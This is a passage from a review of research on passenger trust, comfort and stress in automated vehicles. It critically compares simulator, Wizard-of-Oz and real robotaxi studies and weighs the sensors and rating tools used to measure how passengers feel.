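The women apparently started the supposedly automated ride less stressed than the ordinary one. Their stress could have reached similar levels by rising during the automated ride and falling during the ordinary one, so the opposite trends don't prove that the automated ride was more stressful overall. Subtracting a straight line from each recording would have removed much of this finding, which shows the danger of that method.

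*Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* gives another reason not to treat arousal as distrust. Thirty-seven older adults rode in a Wizard-of-Oz car that stopped once for an expected event and once for an unexpected one. Skin conductance stayed raised after the unexpected stop, but heart rate did not differ significantly between the two stops. Participants still rated their trust highly. A sudden stop can startle people even if they think the car was right to stop, and they may even trust it more afterwards.

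The Ulm researchers measured passengers' skin conductance in both a simulator and a real car, but none of these studies exposed passengers to the same sudden hazard in both. Gemonet and colleagues' results make it likely that passengers, too, would react less strongly in a simulator, but they can't show how much less, or even whether heart rate would rise.

### Models that estimate trust and comfort

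Some researchers train software to estimate passengers' trust or comfort from sensor data, so that an AV could detect unease and drive more gently. *TRUCE-AV* describes a dataset recorded for this purpose. Thirty-one people took two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes in a stationary simulator. The drives included a pedestrian crossing the road, a lorry overtaking and heavy rain with fog. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a screen 17 times in total and reported discomfort continuously.

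The researchers recorded heart rate, gaze direction and facial expressions, and used software to convert the expressions into scores for emotions such as fear and happiness. They did not record skin conductance or breathing. Their best model identified the trust rating with 94.42% accuracy. It relied mostly on the emotion scores and least on heart rate, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how well heart rate reveals trust.

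That accuracy probably also overstates how well the model would work with new people. Participants gave 527 trust ratings, and the researchers filled the gaps by drawing a straight line from each rating to the next. They then cut the recordings into ten-second windows, with a new one starting every tenth of a second. This produced roughly 400,000 examples, each overlapping the next by 99%.

The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. They do not report keeping all of each person's recordings in the same fifth. If they split them, a model could get the right answer by matching a window to an almost identical one from the same person in its training data. The gaze data would make this easier, because the researchers used them raw and gaze direction partly depends on how a person sits. Simple linear models reached only about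 26% accuracy, while models that can memorise examples did far better, as one would expect if they were matching windows in this way.

The comfort results complicate this explanation, because nearly identical windows should have helped there too, yet the best model explained only 17% of the variation in discomfort. The researchers may have divided the data differently for the two tasks, or trust ratings may have been easier to match because they changed more slowly. Either way, the comfort result gives little reason to rely on such a model in a real car.

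Scharringa used a stricter test, evaluating models on passengers whose data were not used to train them. A professional driver took 32 people around the test track, alternating between calm and aggressive laps. A model using only skin conductance identified the driving style with 88.6% accuracy. It was much worse at estimating how safe passengers felt on a five-point scale, getting 30.3% of ratings exactly right, compared with 38.7% for a model that always gave the most common rating.

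The comparison slightly disadvantages the skin-conductance model because Scharringa trained it to give more weight to rare ratings, which means it predicts fewer of the common ones correctly. Adjusting the model with some of each passenger's own ratings raised its accuracy to 58.1%. An operator would therefore have to ask passengers how they felt on several rides before the sensor became useful, and even then the predictions would often be wrong.

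The ability to recognise driving style may depend on real motion. In some scenarios, the aggressive driver was allowed sideways accelerations of up to 8 metres per second squared, which would have made passengers brace themselves hard. Across both styles, skin conductance was related to ratings of comfort and safety, but these relationships largely disappeared when Scharringa looked at each style separately. Skin conductance apparently distinguished violent rides from gentle ones, but not slightly uncomfortable gentle rides from comfortable ones.

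It is also difficult to separate the effects of stress from those of time passing. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) compared the moments after stressful events in a driving simulator with calmer moments at matching times in the session. Given one moment of each kind, its model would score the stressful one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers warn that the model may have detected general arousal or the demands of driving instead of stress, and they call for tests in ordinary driving.

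An older study, *Personalized Driver Stress Detection with Multi-task Neural Networks using Physiological Signals* (2017), used both road and simulator data. The researchers reported that their method worked in both environments, but they tested it on each dataset separately. The results show that the method can learn from either kind of data, but they don't show whether a model trained in a simulator will work on the road.

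None of these studies trained a model on simulator passengers and tested it on passengers in a real car. *TRUCE-AV* contains no road data. In a real car, daylight would affect the camera, a passenger in the back seat would look in different directions, and motion would disturb the heart-rate sensor. The researchers also subtracted each session's average from the heart rate and emotion scores. An AV can't know that average until the ride is over, so a working system would need another way to adjust them.

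In a fair test, researchers would finalise the model before the road rides begin, then try it on new passengers who rate their trust and comfort during the ride. The model would have to predict those ratings better than both a model that always predicts the usual rating and one that uses only the car's speed and acceleration. Without the second comparison, researchers could mistake a model that detects hard braking for one that detects an unhappy passenger.

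## How on-road studies differ from ordinary driverless rides

Many on-road studies do not resemble an ordinary driverless trip. Passengers may sit next to an engineer, ride with a hidden human driver or cross a test site at the speed of a bicycle. Most have volunteered for their first ride in an AV, and they know that someone is recording their reactions. People who book a driverless taxi want to get somewhere, and they travel without any staff on board. When simulator ratings disagree with ratings from the road, researchers usually assume that the simulator is wrong, but that makes sense only if the road ride resembled an ordinary trip.

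### How Wizard-of-Oz rides work

In a Wizard of Oz study, researchers tell the passenger that the car drives itself, while a hidden driver follows a set route in a consistent style. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) names RRADS, the Real Road Autonomous Driving Simulator, as one of the first systems to do this on public roads with commercially available cars. Marionette, a later system based on RRADS, added a non-working steering wheel that participants could turn. This makes it more useful for studying people who expect to share the driving than for studying taxi passengers. Detjen and colleagues hid the driver of a people carrier behind a large screen to find out what people do while an AV drives them.

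Hiding the driver can also block passengers' view of the road, so in Delft, Peng and colleagues had to show their passengers the street on screens. It doesn't always work, either. Bu and colleagues found that the sound of the pedals gave their driver away. Researchers can ask passengers after the ride who they thought was in control, but the question is a clue that there was a trick, and some people will claim they knew all along.

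Passengers who know that a person is driving may still pretend the car is driving itself. This does little harm if researchers want to know what information people would like on a screen. It is a bigger problem when they study trust, because passengers who are pretending have to guess how much they would trust software if it were driving.

Trust ratings from the Ulm simulator suggest how large the error could be. With defensive driving, students trusted a supposed human driver 0.94 points more than supposed automation. If one in five passengers on a Wizard-of-Oz ride realized that a human was driving and rated that driver instead, and the same gap applied, average trust would come out about 0.2 points too high.

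Disbelief would also distort comparisons between driving styles, so it can damage relative as well as absolute validity. In the Ulm study, defensive driving scored 0.70 points higher than sporty driving when the students thought software was in control, but 1.51 points higher when they thought a person was. If one student in five didn't believe software was in control, the measured advantage would be about 0.86 points, nearly a quarter too large.

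In a Wizard-of-Oz ride, a person is still driving the car, even if the disguise is perfect. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, object that such rides cannot faithfully reproduce how real robotaxis drive. A driver can brake gently and keep large gaps on request, as the drivers in Delft did. Imitating the odd decisions of software, such as the hesitant driving of the automated car at Ulm, is much harder because the driver would have to know in advance what the software would get wrong.

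### Safety operators and slow shuttles

Using real automation solves that problem, but it usually puts a safety operator in the car. The operator could raise ratings by reassuring passengers that someone can stop the car, or lower them if hands hovering below the steering wheel suggest that it may need stopping. Operators also explain the vehicle, as in Florida, and would deal with an emergency. Some of the robotaxi users Deng and He interviewed were unsure what to do in an emergency with nobody else in the car, a worry that is much less likely to arise with an operator present.

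Randomly assigning passengers to the same car and route with or without an operator would test how the operator affects their experience. Companies often run rides with an operator first and then without one. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025), the taxi company Dazhong and the robotaxi service Apollo Go ran test rides with safety drivers in one district before starting a driverless trial in another. Comparing passengers' ratings from those two stages would not isolate the operator's effect, because the streets changed and the software probably did too.

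A study ride in a real automated shuttle can be very different from an ordinary trip. Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold recruited 55 people for *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle* to ride in a four-seat shuttle at a test facility in Bristol. Two participants who did not know each other travelled with a safety operative and a researcher, so staff took up half the seats. Each pair made four trips, facing forwards or backwards at a maximum speed of 8 or 16 kilometres per hour.

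Trust differed significantly with both speed and seating direction, but comfort did not differ significantly with either. Comfort may have stayed much the same because both speeds were low. A vehicle braking at the same rate needs about 14 times as much distance to stop from 60 kilometres per hour as from 16, so passengers at the test facility were unlikely to experience the long, hard braking they might experience in a taxi.

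People who trusted the shuttle more also found it more comfortable. Paddeu and colleagues interpret this to mean that trust is an important predictor of comfort. Their explanation is plausible, but a comfortable ride could also raise trust, and people who enjoyed visiting the test site might rate both highly.

Trust and comfort ratings were also higher after the experiment than before it, particularly among people who drove a car every day. Participants had never tried the vehicle when they gave the earlier ratings, so the increase measures how far the shuttle exceeded their expectations. A dull but harmless ride could produce a large increase in people who had feared something worse. The same applies to drivers, whose average trust in *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) rose from 4.84 to 6.12 after they first used a released automated car in real traffic.

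The test facility also removed a common complaint about shuttles, that they are too slow. Paddeu and colleagues cite a German project in which low speed reduced passengers' comfort and acceptance, and a Swiss one in which many participants thought the slow shuttle had a bad effect on other traffic. Passengers at a test site aren't holding up other cars or running late for an appointment, so a slow ride may simply feel safe to them.

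Organisers of public trials may also have an interest in a good result. SUTD's *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point*, a commentary on trials in Singapore, describes trust as the real product of the free rides. Building trust is a reasonable aim for a transport project, but rides planned to win people over are a poor sample of what passengers would get from a regular service.

### First rides in driverless taxis

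Commercial driverless taxis avoid most of these problems because real software drives them at normal speeds in public traffic, with nobody behind the wheel. *Users’ Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how trust changes during a first ride and how the passenger, the system's design and the traffic affect it. Two earlier papers on first rides in Guangzhou, China, describe such changes in detail.

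For *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues put 30 people aged 18 to 36 in a Pony.ai taxi. None had been in an AV before. The ride covered 15 kilometres of city roads in about 40 minutes. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.13. Willingness to use and pay for the service rose significantly among the 20 men but not among the 10 women.

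People who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes interest in new experiences, trusted the taxi more. If open people are also more likely to volunteer for a ride in a driverless car, the average volunteer will trust it more than the average member of the public would.

*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the ride itself, apparently with the same 30 people. During the ride, participants said what they were thinking and rated their trust every two minutes. Trust fluctuated in 16 of them, rose in 11, stayed constant in two and fell in one. The researchers conclude that trust generally increased, but questionnaires given only before and after the ride would have missed the fluctuation, which was the most common pattern.

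| Trust since the last rating | Explanations | People who gave them | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 31 | 21 | Smooth and cautious driving, giving way, coping with complex traffic, a screen showing what the car had detected |
| Fell | 26 | 12 | Puzzling lane changes, not slowing down on a hill, cutting across a bus's path, slow reactions |
| Stayed the same | 24 | 15 | Predictable driving, simple traffic, a familiar road |

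Participants could each give about 20 ratings in 40 minutes, for a total of about 600, so they explained only about one rating in seven. The explanations probably overrepresent moments when something noticeable happened. They still describe events that a Wizard-of-Oz ride would probably leave out. One passenger complained that the taxi drove over a bump that a human would have avoided, and another thought it stupid to wait behind a stopped vehicle instead of changing lanes. A skilled driver instructed to drive smoothly would have avoided the bump and changed lanes.

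Automated vehicles can startle passengers even when the software works as intended. Wang, Hu and colleagues described the rides in 2024 as smooth and free of failures, but according to the later paper, 11 participants reported a total of 14 sudden stops, emergency swerves or abrupt lane changes, often near large lorries or vehicles spraying water.

In these real driverless rides, one researcher sat in the front passenger seat and another sat next to the participant. Participants could not use their phones, and the researchers avoided rush hours. Participants also had to rate their trust 20 times, which gave them a reason to watch the driving closely that a customer answering messages does not have.

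The participants also didn't have to be anywhere by a set time. Most of those who mentioned the taxi's cautious driving liked it, but one said they might not choose an AV when in a hurry, and another said they would use one only if they had time to spare. A study without time pressure will probably overstate how much commuters like cautious driving.

#### Whether the first ride is typical

Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, gave 16 newcomers two rides in a commercial robotaxi, at least three days apart. Trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the first ride. It was still 0.38 points above its original level just before the second ride and 0.59 points above afterwards, almost the same as after the first. Studies of first rides seem to measure people's opinions when they are changing fastest, although 16 young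 people are too few to show how trust develops over months.

The experiment mainly tested a display of the car's planned path. Xie and colleagues covered the display on half of the rides and found that it had no significant effect on trust. They contrast this with a Wizard-of-Oz study in which information about the car's plans did raise trust. Their result does not show that the Wizard-of-Oz finding was an artefact, because, as they acknowledge, their sample could reveal only large effects. The path also appeared at the edge of a screen on which participants were watching documentaries, and part of their payment depended on questions about the films.

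That task did make the study useful for carsickness. All the participants were at least moderately prone to motion sickness, and their symptoms increased significantly during the rides. The median score on a sickness questionnaire rose from 3.1 to 9.7 without the path display and from 2.4 to 5.6 with it, but the difference between these increases was not significant. A cautious driverless taxi can evidently make susceptible passengers feel worse within half an hour, but the study didn't compare it with a human-driven one.

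### What customers do without researchers on board

The commercial services are far larger than these experiments. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports that Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 13.8 million driverless trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025. Deng and He put the total for the Chinese service Apollo Go at 17 million rides by November 2025.

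Waymo's California trips carried an average of 1.4 passengers, which means at least about 60% of them carried only one person. Riding alone is therefore normal in these taxis, whereas at least one researcher accompanied every participant in the Guangzhou experiments.

Some customers relax enough to fall asleep. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep during a six-minute trip and woke nearly an hour after it ended, when firefighters opened the door. A remote assistant had tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and officials said about 3% of such calls led to a hospital visit.

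These calls cover only passengers whom the remote assistants could not wake. They exclude anyone who dozed and woke up on arrival, and the companies do not publish figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how common sleeping is. Sleeping is also an ambiguous sign of trust. In Lee and See's terms, it is an extreme form of reliance, but a drunk or exhausted passenger may not have decided to rely on the vehicle.

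A researcher who asks for a trust rating every two minutes will never observe a passenger who cannot be woken at the end of a ride. Even without the interruptions, a small study would probably miss this. If it happened on one ride in a thousand, a study of 30 rides would have about a 3% chance of including a case, and the chance would be lower if the rides took place in the daytime with sober volunteers.

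Interviews can reach people who have ridden without a researcher present. Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. Five of the 18 had taken at least ten rides, and one had taken more than 100. Many had first tried a robotaxi because it was cheap, someone recommended it or they were curious. Regular users may ride for different reasons than volunteers on a first ride, even if both groups started out curious.

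The interviewees treated the cabin as a semi-private space where they felt free to do personal things, although they remained aware of the cameras and adjusted their behaviour. They also valued consistent driving from one trip to the next, which passengers can't judge on a first ride. Some felt anxious about having less control, while others thought a taxi that drove cautiously and obeyed traffic laws was safer than one with a human driver and removed the risk of conflict with the driver.

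The interviews have their own weaknesses. Participants had to remember rides from up to six months earlier, and Deng and He recruited them through social media and personal contacts. Nobody in the interviews or the Guangzhou experiments was older than 36, so these studies provide little evidence about how pensioners experience driverless taxis.

### Why taxi data cannot replace experiments

Customers choose to ride in driverless cars, so we cannot infer from their opinions how a ride would affect everyone else. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. Of those who had taken a driverless ride, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea of riding in such a car, compared with 5% of those who had never taken one.

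Self-selection could produce this gap even if rides changed nobody's mind. Out of every 100 adults, about two had ridden and felt very comfortable, three had ridden and felt less comfortable, and five had not ridden but felt very comfortable. If the rides had no effect, very comfortable people must have been about nine times as likely as others to take one. That difference is large but not implausible for a voluntary service. The experiments in Guangzhou suggest that rides do raise trust, so self-selection and the rides themselves probably both contribute to the gap.

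*Human factors, user requirements and user acceptance of ride-sharing in automated vehicles*, an overview of research on shared AVs, found that online surveys and real-world studies partly contradicted each other on people's willingness to use them. One possible reason is that the survey respondents had never tried an AV. Studies of passengers also leave out other people the service affects. *Who moves with the robotaxi*, an analysis of public comments, found that passengers described good experiences, while pedestrians expressed more resistance than interest in trying a ride and motorists were defensive.

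Researchers could separate the effect of riding from the choice to ride by giving out free-ride vouchers at random. Suppose 45% of people with a voucher take a ride, compared with 5% of people without one, and average trust is later 0.2 points higher in the voucher group. The vouchers therefore led an extra 40% of that group to ride. If the vouchers affected trust only by leading people to ride, riding raised those people's trust by an average of 0.2 divided by 0.4, or half a point. The result would not apply to people who refuse even a free ride.

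Information about the vehicle is also hard to get. Robotaxi companies in California have to report to the state regulator, but Abdelhalim found the public versions heavily redacted, leaving little more than monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles. These totals don't show whether passengers liked a particular lane change. The motion sensor that Xie and colleagues attached to an armrest recorded how hard the taxi braked, but not why. When a passenger in Guangzhou complained that the taxi had cut across a bus's path, only the company's records could have shown how close the bus was and whether the software had detected it.

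Taxi rides also differ from the trips people might make in a private AV. In the Shanghai service, for example, passengers have to get in and out at designated stops. Deng and He's interviewees complained about fixed pick-up and drop-off points too. When passengers rate such a trip overall, their rating may partly reflect the walk to the taxi.

### Blind and low-vision passengers

Most simulators convey little of what matters in a ride to people who cannot see the screens. A fixed-base simulator gives a totally blind passenger recorded sound and perhaps some vibration, and the virtual street shown in a headset adds nothing. Ma and colleagues argue that simulators designed mainly for sighted drivers omit the sound, touch and body motion that strongly affect how safe blind passengers feel.

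They therefore took 16 blind or low-vision people, seven of them totally blind, on road trips in a people carrier. A sighted driver imitated an AV and kept silent to preserve the illusion. Up to three participants at a time discussed the ride with a moderator during the trip. Afterwards, the participants handled objects such as a heat pad, magnets and soft clay, which represented different ways for a car to communicate through touch.

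Participants began with high "faith", as the researchers call it, in fully automated vehicles, but wanted information during the ride before they would trust one. They preferred a voice to touch signals, which were often hard to interpret or act on. They also wanted to enjoy the trip and feel connected to the world outside. A study of safety warnings alone would have missed these needs.

The ride had real motion and street sounds, but it shared the usual limits of a Wizard-of-Oz study. The risk of participants detecting the hidden driver may have been higher here, because blind passengers rely heavily on hearing and the sound of the pedals had revealed the driver to sighted people in Bu and colleagues' study. The participants' trust in automation was also not tested by the mistakes that real software makes.

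The study also left out much of the difficulty of travelling alone, because participants could bring support workers and research staff were on board. A blind customer of a driverless taxi has to find the right car, get in and later step out safely without a driver's help. If the service uses fixed stops, the customer must also get to and from those stops. Researchers who want ratings during such a trip will need spoken questions or controls that people can use by touch, because blind passengers can't see picture scales such as the Self-Assessment Manikin.

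## What field measurement tools must show

Driverless taxi rides could be a good check on simulator findings, but only if researchers can record how passengers feel without turning the trip into an experiment. Schneider and colleagues ran eight studies to find out which tools work in real automated vehicles. They tried questionnaires, a rating app and sensors for brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, head movement and speech, and dropped the ones that were impractical or uninformative.

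### The Karlsruhe studies

The team, based in Karlsruhe, Germany, used a six-seat shuttle and an Audi estate car, both running the same driving software.

| Study | Setting | People | What the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shuttle in real traffic | 36 | Questionnaires |
| 2 | Film clips indoors | 11 | Rating app, brain activity, heart rate |
| 3 | Shuttle on a quiet campus | 6 | Rating app, brain activity, camera |
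| 4 | Car in real traffic | 10 | Brain activity, heart rate, breathing |
| 5 | Car in real traffic | 16 | Head movements on video |
| 6 | Bicycle in real traffic | 18 | Head movements on video |
| 7 | Shuttle in real traffic | 14 | Rating app, questionnaires, camera, voice |
| 8 | Car in real traffic | 32 | Rating app, questionnaires, breathing, camera, voice |

Schneider and colleagues report 144 participants, but the numbers in their table add up to 143. Of these, 108 were AV passengers in real traffic. The others watched films, rode around the campus or cycled. Nobody took the same ride in a simulator, so the studies cannot measure how simulator and road experiences differ. They can only show how researchers might collect the road data for such a comparison.

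Before a ride, passengers rated 17 statements about automated driving, new technology and trust in machines. Afterwards, they answered questions on topics including perceived safety, trust, enjoyment and sense of control, and said how much they would pay for a ten-minute ride.

In the first study, 18 people rode with a display of the shuttle's driving data and 18 rode without it. Those who had the display gave significantly higher ratings for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control, but not for anything else. Schneider and colleagues concluded that this validated the questionnaire. The result shows that a change inside the vehicle can change people's answers, but a questionnaire that mostly measured interest in gadgets would probably have shown a difference too.

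The questionnaire also gave only one set of answers for an eight-minute ride, so the researchers couldn't tell which moments had bothered people. They built their emoji app, SAMotion, to identify those moments. When a passenger taps a rating, the app sends it to the vehicle's computer, which stores it with the driving data.

### Capturing the right feeling in a moving car

The researchers checked the app indoors with eleven people, who watched film clips chosen to provoke emotions. Six rated the clips with the original manikin pictures and five with the app. The two groups ranked the clips similarly for pleasantness (correlation 0.88), arousal (0.71) and feeling in control (0.90). Judging by the reported p-values, there were only about nine clips.

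This is reasonable evidence that three emojis can replace five manikins for rating films, but weak evidence about rides, because film clips provoke stronger and more varied emotions than a car that brakes slightly late. A correlation also doesn't measure differences in the overall level of the ratings. It would have been the same if everyone using the app had rated every clip as calmer by the same amount.

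In the car, passengers chose which events to rate. During the final study, they rated most events negative or neutral and almost none positive. They may have enjoyed very little of the ride, or they may have used the tablet only when something bothered them.

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Karlsruhe app could miss pleasant moments. Thirty-two people in a moving-base simulator used a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10 throughout the ride. Comfort fell as the car cornered and braked, then recovered and sometimes rose above neutral once the car had stopped safely. Passengers who only report problems would leave out that relief. The *TRUCE-AV* researchers avoided this by asking for trust ratings after uneventful stretches as well as after events, and researchers using the app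 could do the same.

The same experiment suggests a better way to check a rating tool. The simulator replayed test-track recordings of a calm and a more dynamic driving style. In some runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car at a stop sign. The car moved identically with and without the pedestrian, except for how long it stood still.

The pedestrian roughly doubled the drop in comfort when the car drove in the dynamic style, but made no significant difference in the calm style. What passengers felt through the seat cannot explain this, so they were probably reacting to what might happen to the pedestrian. The researchers had also told them before some runs that the car might hit the pedestrian, which may have strengthened the effect.

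A tool for measuring perceived safety should detect a similar difference in a real car. Researchers could test this on a closed track, with a trained pedestrian crossing at a safe distance in half the runs. Safety ratings should fall in those runs, but smoothness ratings should hardly change because the motion stays the same. If both ratings fell equally, the tool would be measuring general unease.

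Even a well-tested rating is hard to compare across studies. Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Passengers’ Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving*, point out that researchers have no commonly accepted, validated scales for comfort or perceived safety in AVs. Researchers use scales of 5, 11 or 100 points, and a high number can mean comfort in one study and discomfort in another.

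### Why brain and heart signals were dropped

The team measured brain activity with a four-electrode consumer headband. On the campus, a model trained on its recordings classified with 84% accuracy whether passengers were looking at a tablet or at the road. But accuracy was about 10% better when the researchers left in disturbances such as eye blinks. They suspect the model had partly learned to recognise blinks or head movements, which a camera can record more easily.

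The headband also had an irregular sampling rate and inconsistent timestamps. The team had earlier got much better results on another dataset with at least 12 electrodes, but such equipment is awkward to use in a car, and electrodes that stick out from the head could be dangerous during hard braking. These are good reasons to leave brain activity out of passenger studies, at least until better equipment is available.

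The evidence against using heart rate is weaker. Ten people wore a smartwatch in the automated car, and their heart rates showed no significant relationship with the driving data or with how they felt. But with only ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The researchers had also left the rating app out of this study because using it would have caused extra head movements, so they had no ratings from during the ride to compare with heart rate at each moment. They had practical reasons for dropping the watch, but they did not show that heart rate is uninformative.

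#### What the researchers kept

Breathing looked more promising in the same ten people. They tended to breathe fastest at similar places along the route, and something notable had happened at several of these. At others, the fast breathing had no obvious cause, and the researchers thought that passengers might have been talking to the safety operator. They added voice recording to the final study to check.

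The first speech-recognition model used to transcribe the recordings, from 2022, invented words for more than half the passengers. A 2026 model repeated some words but invented none, and it could separate the passenger's voice from the operator's. Researchers could use the separated voices to find and remove breathing data recorded during conversations. Schneider and colleagues do not report doing this before they mapped the breathing peaks.

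The researchers kept the camera mainly to see where passengers were looking. Their best model, trained on videos of car passengers and cyclists, estimated head direction in the car with 97.31% accuracy. A tablet in the passenger's hands filmed the face from too low an angle, so they mounted a phone on the windscreen in the final set-up.

Reading emotions from the same video is much less reliable. Van Elburg and colleagues analysed the faces of 24 people during the most uncomfortable ride, which combined the dynamic driving style with the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and fear was the emotion the software detected least. This is a problem for the trust model in *TRUCE-AV*, which relied mostly on emotion scores from faces. Passengers might look more frightened in a real car, but someone would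 have to test that.

Van Elburg and colleagues also tested whether a body signal improves comfort estimates based on data the car already records. Their model's average error on the ten-point knob was 1.33 points using the car's acceleration, 1.66 using skin conductance, and 1.35 using both. Adding skin conductance did not reduce the average error, but every passenger experienced the same motion, and a body signal might be more useful on varied rides. The Karlsruhe breathing belt should be tested in the same way.

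### Measuring without changing the ride

Passengers who expect to rate events will look for them. Those holding a tablet also look down more often, which can contribute to carsickness, and a chest belt constantly reminds passengers of the experiment. Van Elburg and colleagues acknowledge that collecting ratings may affect how people experience a ride. Schneider and colleagues saw a related problem when they left the app out of their fourth study, but they used the app and the belt together in the final study.

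Researchers can test how the measuring equipment affects passengers by randomly giving half of them the full equipment and the other half only a questionnaire at the end. If the equipment has little effect, the two groups should report similar comfort, trust and sickness. Researchers could also use a hidden camera to compare how much each group looked at the road, if passengers had consented to being filmed without knowing exactly when.

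If researchers are willing to ignore a difference of up to half a standard deviation, they need about 70 passengers in each group for an 80% chance of passing such an equivalence test when the equipment has no effect. That is nearly as many people as took part in all eight Karlsruhe studies, but one such test could support many later studies with the same equipment.

### Keeping time and reporting lost data

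To find out what a passenger was reacting to, researchers have to line up the sensor recordings with the car's. In the final Karlsruhe study, the phone's data reached the car's computer with an average delay of 200 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. The delay is small enough for finding a stressful junction, but it could obscure whether a passenger reacted before or after the brakes came on.

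Researchers cannot tell from the average how much the delay varied. They can subtract a constant delay, but not one that jumps between 50 and 500 milliseconds. Schneider and colleagues note that satellite time from the phone and the car should nearly agree, so analysis after the ride can avoid most of the problem. A simple check would be to tap the phone, the belt and a motion sensor in the car together at the start and end of every ride, and report how far apart the taps appear in the recordings.

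*A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics* (Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system built by Siemens. A central clock set by satellite time synchronizes all the instruments. The electric test car carries six cameras, five radars, a laser scanner and accelerometers on the roof and seat rail. Passengers wear an eye tracker and sensors for heartbeat and skin conductance, and turn a dial to rate their comfort continuously.

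| | Karlsruhe final study | Siemens set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Automated car with a safety operator | Car driven by an expert, hidden on some laps |
| Place | City traffic | Closed track near Darmstadt |
| People | 32 | 23 |
| Ratings during the ride | Emojis, when passengers chose to tap | Dial, continuous |
| Body signals | Breathing | Heartbeat, skin conductance, eye movements |
| Timing | Wireless, with an average delay of 200 milliseconds | Shared satellite time base |

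The Siemens equipment is better for studying quick reactions, and the Karlsruhe equipment is closer to what an ordinary passenger might tolerate. Neither team has yet shown that the body signals it records can be used to tell how passengers feel. Devriendt and colleagues give only qualitative results. In one example, a passenger's comfort fell as the car closed in on the vehicle ahead, and skin conductance rose afterwards. In Karlsruhe, breathing peaks came shortly before the ratings instead. A dial that passengers already hold is quicker to use than an app, so a delay measured with one tool may not apply to the other.

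Recordings are also more likely to go missing at certain moments and for certain people. A sensor belt may slip during hard braking, and if researchers discard those moments, the ride will look calmer than it was. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded eight of their 32 participants from the facial analysis because of inconsistent ratings or because the software could not read their faces reliably. They list glasses, looking down and skin tone among the causes. A tool that fails more often for some groups will misrepresent passengers even if it is accurate for everyone else.

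Scharringa, who used the Siemens system on the same track, reports that one of 32 passengers had no usable skin-conductance recording and that measurement errors ruled out six laps by other passengers, leaving 118 of the 128 laps. Schneider and colleagues give no such figures for their breathing belt. Reports should state how much usable data each sensor produced, separately for calm stretches and for the events under study.

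Reports should also include faults in the vehicle. In their seventh study, passengers preferred a shuttle display with speed and laser-scanner images to one with a map and an automation indicator, contrary to the researchers' expectations. One explanation they offer is that the group with the map had more technical problems. Without a record of those problems for each ride, nobody can tell whether passengers disliked the display or the technical problems.

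### Breathing peaks and chance

For each of the 32 passengers in the final study, the researchers marked the ten places on the route where the passenger breathed fastest. They divided the route into 25-metre blocks and counted the marks in each. One block, where the car changed lanes and came closer to the kerb than usual, had marks from six passengers. The other hotspots were at junctions.

This method always produces ten marks per person, even for someone who was relaxed throughout. Researchers therefore need to know how many of the 320 marks would land in a block by chance. Schneider and colleagues do not give the length of the route, but if it was 6 kilometres, there were 240 blocks, with an average of 1.3 marks each.

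A car spends much longer in some blocks than in others, so the average is not a fair baseline for every block. If the car waits at a junction and takes five times as long as average to get through a block, nearly 7 marks would be expected there by chance, from about six different people. Researchers should therefore expect hotspots at junctions even if breathing had nothing to do with the driving.

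The hotspot at the lane change is harder to dismiss. If the car had spent equal time in every block, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of finding marks from six people in at least one of the 240. But the car was travelling at more than 30 kilometres per hour at the lane change, so it probably spent less time in that block than average. If it spent half the average time there, the chance of finding such a cluster in any of 240 blocks with equally short visits would be about 1%.

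However, the researchers looked for an explanation after finding the hotspot, and most stretches of city road contain something that could seem to explain a hotspot. The location is also less precise than it looks on the map. At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 56 metres in that time, or more than two blocks.

Researchers could calculate a proper baseline by shifting each passenger's breathing record by a random amount of time and counting the marks again. This would preserve the car's waiting times and each person's breathing pattern but remove any link between them. After repeating this thousands of times, researchers could accept a hotspot only if it had more marks than the busiest block in 95% of the shifted versions. They should then check whether new passengers breathe faster at the same place.

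The app ratings need the same check. Their hotspots appeared shortly after the breathing hotspots, which Schneider and colleagues interpret as the body reacting before the passenger gives a rating. That may be right, but ratings would also cluster at junctions simply because the car spends more time there. The evidence would be stronger if individual passengers tapped the app soon after their own breathing peaks more often than they do in the shuffled data.

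### Who rides, where and in what

Schneider and colleagues use the average answer to the 17 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, to divide participants into four groups:

- Enthusiasts average 4.5 or more.
- Pragmatists average at least 3.25 but less than 4.5.
- Conservatives average between 2.75 and 3.25.
- Rejectors average 2.75 or less.

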